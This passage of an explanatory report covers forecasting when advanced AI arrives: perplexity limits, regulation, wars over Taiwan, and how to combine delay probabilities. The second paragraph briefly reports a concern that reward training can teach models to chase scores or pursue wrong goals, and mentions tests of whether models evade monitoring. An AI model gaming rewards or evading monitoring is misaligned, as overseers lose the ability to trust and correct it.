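A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, a more capable model. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. At the past year's pace, a gain that size takes about 13 months, so developers could make a lot of progress without crossing the limit.

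Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit could make AI less safe. He would combine several checks, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors inside companies and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor.

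OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which weakens part of this criticism. Pretraining also seems to matter more now than it did for those older models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from thezvi, reports OpenAI scores that change little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 but improve greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. One METR employee, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity is still difficult to compare between companies because they divide text differently and train on different data.

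A perplexity limit would cause no delay until a developer reached it. After that, if pretraining accounts for half of progress and everything else continued, each year at the limit would delay progress by up to six months. The lasting delay would be smaller if developers could prepare better pretraining methods while they waited, and larger if the safety milestone took years to meet.

### Could rules speed AI up?

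Rules might also speed up AI development by increasing customers' trust in AI or reducing investors' uncertainty. More sales would pay for more chips once fabs had spare capacity.

The best evidence that clear rules can save time comes from medicine. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of a new type took 34% (about seven months) longer to win American approval than later ones. Approval times fell when regulators published objective guidelines for what companies had to show. This supports clear rules where approval is already compulsory, but it doesn't show that introducing an approval requirement speeds up development.

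Evidence that safety rules would increase demand for AI is weaker. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its safety practices and that customers sometimes respond similarly, but he has an interest in saying so. Many people distrust AI companies, yet ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users without a federal safety law.

Regulation can also discourage investment. OpenAI paused its Stargate data center project in Britain, blaming regulation and high energy costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. OpenAI said it would resume the project when both could support long-term investment. Because it gave two reasons, it's unclear how much regulation mattered. The pause also may not delay advanced AI, since OpenAI could use the money or chips elsewhere.

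## Combining the effects in one forecast

A forecaster with separate estimates for wars, rivalry and regulation still has to combine them into one date. One method is to list everything that could go wrong, estimate the chance of avoiding each problem, and multiply the results. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this in unusual detail. Objections to its result suggest a better method.

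### Ten chances multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether, by 2043, AI would do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
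| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| People don't deliberately stall AI | 70% |
| AI systems don't cause or advise a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't push AI past the deadline | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| A depression doesn't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The 70% chance of avoiding a delay from war comes from an estimated 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and an estimated 75% chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war causes a missed deadline, which leaves 70%. The 70% chance of avoiding deliberate stalling was a guess that the economic benefits of AI would outweigh public fear of it.

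The probabilities of the five technical conditions multiply to about 1%. Those of the other five multiply to 38%, so even if the technical conditions were certain to be met, war, regulation or other disruptions would probably delay the technology past the deadline.

### Objections to the multiplication

Multiplying many chances gives a low number even when each is fairly high, so small errors matter a lot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a famous failure from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.

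Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this error by adjusting each estimate to assume that the earlier conditions had been met. Critics in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* found places where the two had not adjusted enough. The fifth condition requires an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably put fabs in many countries. A war over Taiwan would then do less damage than it would today. Sanders conceded that their odds might rely too heavily on how concentrated chipmaking is today.

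The fixed 2043 deadline causes a separate problem. Suppose a war delays AI by three years. AI that was due in 2041 would arrive in 2044 and miss the deadline, while AI that was due in 2030 would arrive in 2033, ten years before the deadline. The delay is the same, but the multiplication counts it as a complete failure in the first case and as having no effect in the second.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AI of this kind arrived before the deadline, it would be in the last five years, so they thought a war would often decide whether it arrived in time. When they moved the deadline to 2100, their estimated chance of avoiding derailment by war rose from 70% to 90%, and their overall probability rose from 0.4% to 41%. They advised readers who expected such AI within five or ten years to use substantially lower odds of derailment.

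Their list also leaves out events that could speed AI up. One critic added three: an international race, a burst of investment from rapid economic growth, and breakthroughs by an AI that is brilliant but too expensive for ordinary work. Giving each a 5% chance of bringing AI before the deadline raised the result from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each would raise it to about 3%. The critic admitted that a boost would rarely be large enough if AI was decades behind schedule. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable.

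### Technical assumptions that have aged

Several of the technical estimates now look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that a single company could raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for a speculative project. Five American technology companies are projected to invest more than $600 billion between them in 2026. In their 2023 paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave only a 67% chance of finding 100 gigawatts of power for AI by 2043 if AI needed that much. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027 alone.

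They expected AI that fell short of their definition to speed up research only gradually, because money limited research more than the number of clever people did. METR has since estimated that AI's help accounts for most of a near doubling in Anthropic's pace.

The cost estimate relied on a comparison with the human brain, which was assumed to perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A critic pointed out that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. If driving uses even 1% of the brain's computing, the comparison implies that a car needs at least 10,000 times as much computing as those cars used. Sanders replied that the cars coped badly with unfamiliar places. Driverless taxis have since spread to more American cities, which weakens that reply.

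The estimate for robots is less out of date, since no company sells a cheap robot that can do most physical jobs. But many AI milestones don't require robots. If a milestone is expected in the next few years, almost no war or law would delay it past 2043, so a forecaster learns more by estimating the delay in months.

### A calculation in months

Forecasts measured in months can include gains as well as losses. The numbers below are invented to show the method, assuming that the three events are independent and that their effects add up.

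| Event | Chance | Effect on a distant milestone | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war cuts off Taiwan's chips | 10% | 24 months lost | 2.4 months lost |
| Governments agree on a long pause | 10% | 12 months lost | 1.2 months lost |
| Rivalry brings extra investment | 50% | 3 months gained | 1.5 months gained |
| Total | | | 2.1 months lost |

The average is a delay of 2.1 months, but the median is zero. There is an 81% chance that neither the war nor the pause happens. Half of that time rivalry brings the milestone forward by three months, and half the time nothing changes. The full range of outcomes is therefore:

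- three months early, 40.5%
- on time, 40.5%
- at least nine months late, 19%

Listed from earliest to latest, the middle outcome is "on time."

Reporting only the median would hide a nearly one-in-five chance of losing nine months or more, while the average alone would suggest that a short delay is likely, even though the milestone is more than twice as likely to come early as late. If the chance of war rises from 10% to 15%, the average delay grows by 1.2 months but the median stays at zero.

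An event can't delay a milestone that developers have already reached. Suppose the chances in the table cover the next four years, with the risk spread evenly. About a fifth of that risk falls before a milestone due in ten months, so the average delay to that milestone is about two weeks at most. The average is probably less than that, because a war that starts shortly before a milestone can't delay it by the full 24 months. If a war cuts progress to a fifth of its normal pace with one month of work left, that work takes five months, and the milestone is four months late.

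The baseline date is uncertain too. On the blog of AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI timelines, one forecaster explained that the late dates are spread over more years than the early ones, partly because the group expects compute and human labor to grow more slowly further ahead. A later baseline date leaves more time for wars and laws to slow development, so the average delay is longer.

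A short computer program can take account of all this:

1. Pick a baseline date for the milestone at random from an existing forecast.
2. Go through the following years in order, deciding at random whether each event happens and letting earlier events change the odds of later ones.
3. Move the milestone after each event, and stop when developers reach it.
4. Repeat several thousand times, then report the average, the median and the chance of a long delay.

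The third step matters because a delay gives other events more time to happen. A pause that delays a milestone by a year also exposes it to another year's risk of war.

### Events that change one another's odds

A war could make a pause less likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, there would be secret government projects, attacks on fabs and data centers, and little room for safety research or cooperation. In the example, if war made a pause impossible, the overall chance of a pause would fall from 10% to 9%, and the average delay from 2.1 months to 2.0. State control could change the result more, in either direction, because a government might give one developer everyone's chips or lose its own chips to sabotage.

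A small war can also affect the odds of a larger one. In May 2026 the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan because the Iran war was using up American munitions, according to X-Risk Daily's *US pauses $14bn Taiwan arms sale amid Iran conflict* (2026). If a weaker Taiwan raised the chance of the 24-month loss from 10% to 12%, the average delay would grow by about two weeks. The Iran war's direct effect on chips, energy and money was probably less than a month, so this indirect effect could matter as much.

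Progress in AI can itself make war and regulation more likely. Without this effect, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have put the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at roughly 30% and of a global war at roughly 10%. They raised their combined estimate to 40% because a country about to lose its economic or military standing to a rival's AI might attack first.

Rivalry makes a pause less likely because each government fears that the other would cheat, but a serious accident could overcome that fear. To include this in the example, suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI accident bad enough to alarm both governments, and that the chance of a long pause is 40% after such an accident and 2.5% without one. The overall chance is still 10%, since 20% of 40% is 8% and 80% of 2.5% is 2%.

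| What the forecaster knows | Chance of a long pause | Average delay | Chance of losing 9 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about an accident | 10% | 2.1 months | 19% |
| An accident has happened | 40% | 5.7 months | 46% |
| No accident will happen | 2.5% | 1.2 months | 12% |

Linking the accident to the pause leaves today's average at 2.1 months, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent, as long as the overall chance of each is right. But the forecaster needs the link to know how much to change the forecast after an accident. A forecaster who treated the events as independent would leave the chance of a pause at 10% when it had risen to 40%.

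When delays overlap, their combined effect is less than their sum. If the war and the pause together delay AI development by 24 months instead of 36, the average in the original example falls by only 0.12 months, because the two happen together just 1% of the time. Overlap would matter much more between two likely events, such as a moratorium on data centers and a shortage of equipment for them.

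### What published forecasts leave out

Anyone adding a delay to someone else's forecast needs to check first whether the forecast already includes it. Some of the best-known forecasts now leave out government slowdowns on purpose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admit that they were unclear about this before, and that some of them made this assumption while their supplementary materials implied the opposite. They give government intervention as an example of what they exclude, so it's less clear how they would treat a war that destroyed fabs.

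One of their milestones is the "Automated Coder," an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Halstead gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030. If a war or a law delayed it past that date in 15% of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived in time, the chance would fall to 51% (0.60 × 0.85). Multiplying works here because both percentages refer to the same deadline. Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder much sooner, which leaves less time for a war or law to interfere.

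AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption." Its combined forecast of 36.6 years to human-level AI therefore assumes no major war, though respondents may have disagreed about whether a strict law counted as a disruption.

The forecasting platform Metaculus sets no such condition in its question about when the first general AI system will arrive. Its users list a collapse in AI funding among the factors that could change the date, and for a weaker form of general AI they also list a war started by China. Their forecasts should already partly account for these events.

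| Forecast | War | Regulation | Does a forecaster need to add a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Included | Included | No |
| AI Impacts | Left out | Unclear | Yes, for war |
| Metaculus | Included | Included | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Unclear | Left out | Yes, for regulation |

Some forecasts assume a particular rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) applies the group's model to two proposals. One would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The other would bar them from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

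The compute rule causes most of its delay while AI is relatively weak. The rule on older models allows faster progress at first but slows it more once AI is very capable. Two rules could therefore delay superintelligence by the same amount but delay an earlier milestone by very different amounts, so a forecaster can't assume that the delay to one milestone also applies to another.

Forecasts that assume a war are much less substantial. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a play-money prediction market, gave an 18% chance that military research would outweigh the damage to chip supplies. One of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' critics gave a similar figure, 20%, for the chance that an invasion would make advanced AI more likely by 2043. Both figures are about the direction of the effect, not its size. The market also pays out only if there is a war, so traders have little reason to research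 the question.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which forecasters estimated the chance of a major government restricting the release of an AI model. For many of the survey's questions, they had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. Such answers can help with the second step of the computer program, where faster AI changes the odds of regulation. A forecaster would still have to estimate how much a restriction would slow AI.

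### Common errors

These mistakes can easily be larger than the effect someone is trying to measure:

- **Counting a shock twice.** Adding 2.1 months to a Metaculus date would include the risk of war once in the users' forecasts and again in the adjustment.
- **Adding medians.** An event with a 10% chance has a median effect of zero. Ten independent events of that kind would still add up to zero, although there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happens.
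- **Mistaking a sign for a cause.** In a small Metaculus forecast, 19 people put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 10% if China disavows force and 41% if it doesn't. A disavowal would mostly be evidence that China already preferred peace. Persuading Beijing to sign one would not necessarily cut the risk by 31 points.
- **Giving one exact answer.** If the chance of war in the example is 5%, the average delay is 0.9 months. If it is 20%, the average is 4.5 months. Forecasts of war are rarely precise enough to choose between those figures, so the result should be a range.

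### Which news should change an estimate

An event is worth watching for if it has a reasonable chance of happening and could change a forecast substantially. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this idea in *Conditional Trees* to choose forecasting questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters, collected 75 questions, and estimated how much knowing each answer would improve a forecast of human extinction.

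The same test works for delays. In the example, an accident has a 20% chance of happening. Learning that it will happen would change the average delay by 3.6 months, and learning that it won't would change it by 0.9 months, which makes the expected change about 1.4 months. A poll that raised the chance of a long pause from 10% to 11% would change the average delay by less than four days.

| News that should change an estimate | What it changes | Weaker news to discount |
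|---|---|---|
| More AI chips made and packaged outside Taiwan | Months lost in a war | Announcements of new fabs |
| China stops ships or flights to Taiwan | Chance of a chip cut-off | Speeches and routine exercises |
| A limit on training survives a court challenge | Chance and date of a legal delay | Bills and draft rules |
| The United States and China inspect each other's data centers | Chance of a long joint pause | Promises to exchange views |
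| AI causes deaths or enormous damage | Chance of a law or treaty | Alarming tests that hurt nobody |
| Developers move compute into research when a rival catches up | Months gained from rivalry | Higher spending on chips |

Legal news needs particular care because a rule can take effect long after the decision to regulate. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog points out that writing a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge can freeze it while companies sue. A rule that an agency started writing today would come too late to affect a milestone nine or ten months away, unless developers changed their plans in advance.

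Calls for cooperation are also only a first step, and a successful trial of ways to verify an agreement would be better evidence that a pause is coming. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank recommends using the talks with China to prepare methods of verification.

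An estimate should also change when there is no news. Suppose the 20% chance of an accident covers two years, with the risk spread evenly, and the first year passes without one. The chance of an accident in the second year is then 11%. If nothing else has changed, the chance of a long pause falls from 10% to about 7%, and the average delay from 2.1 months to 1.7.
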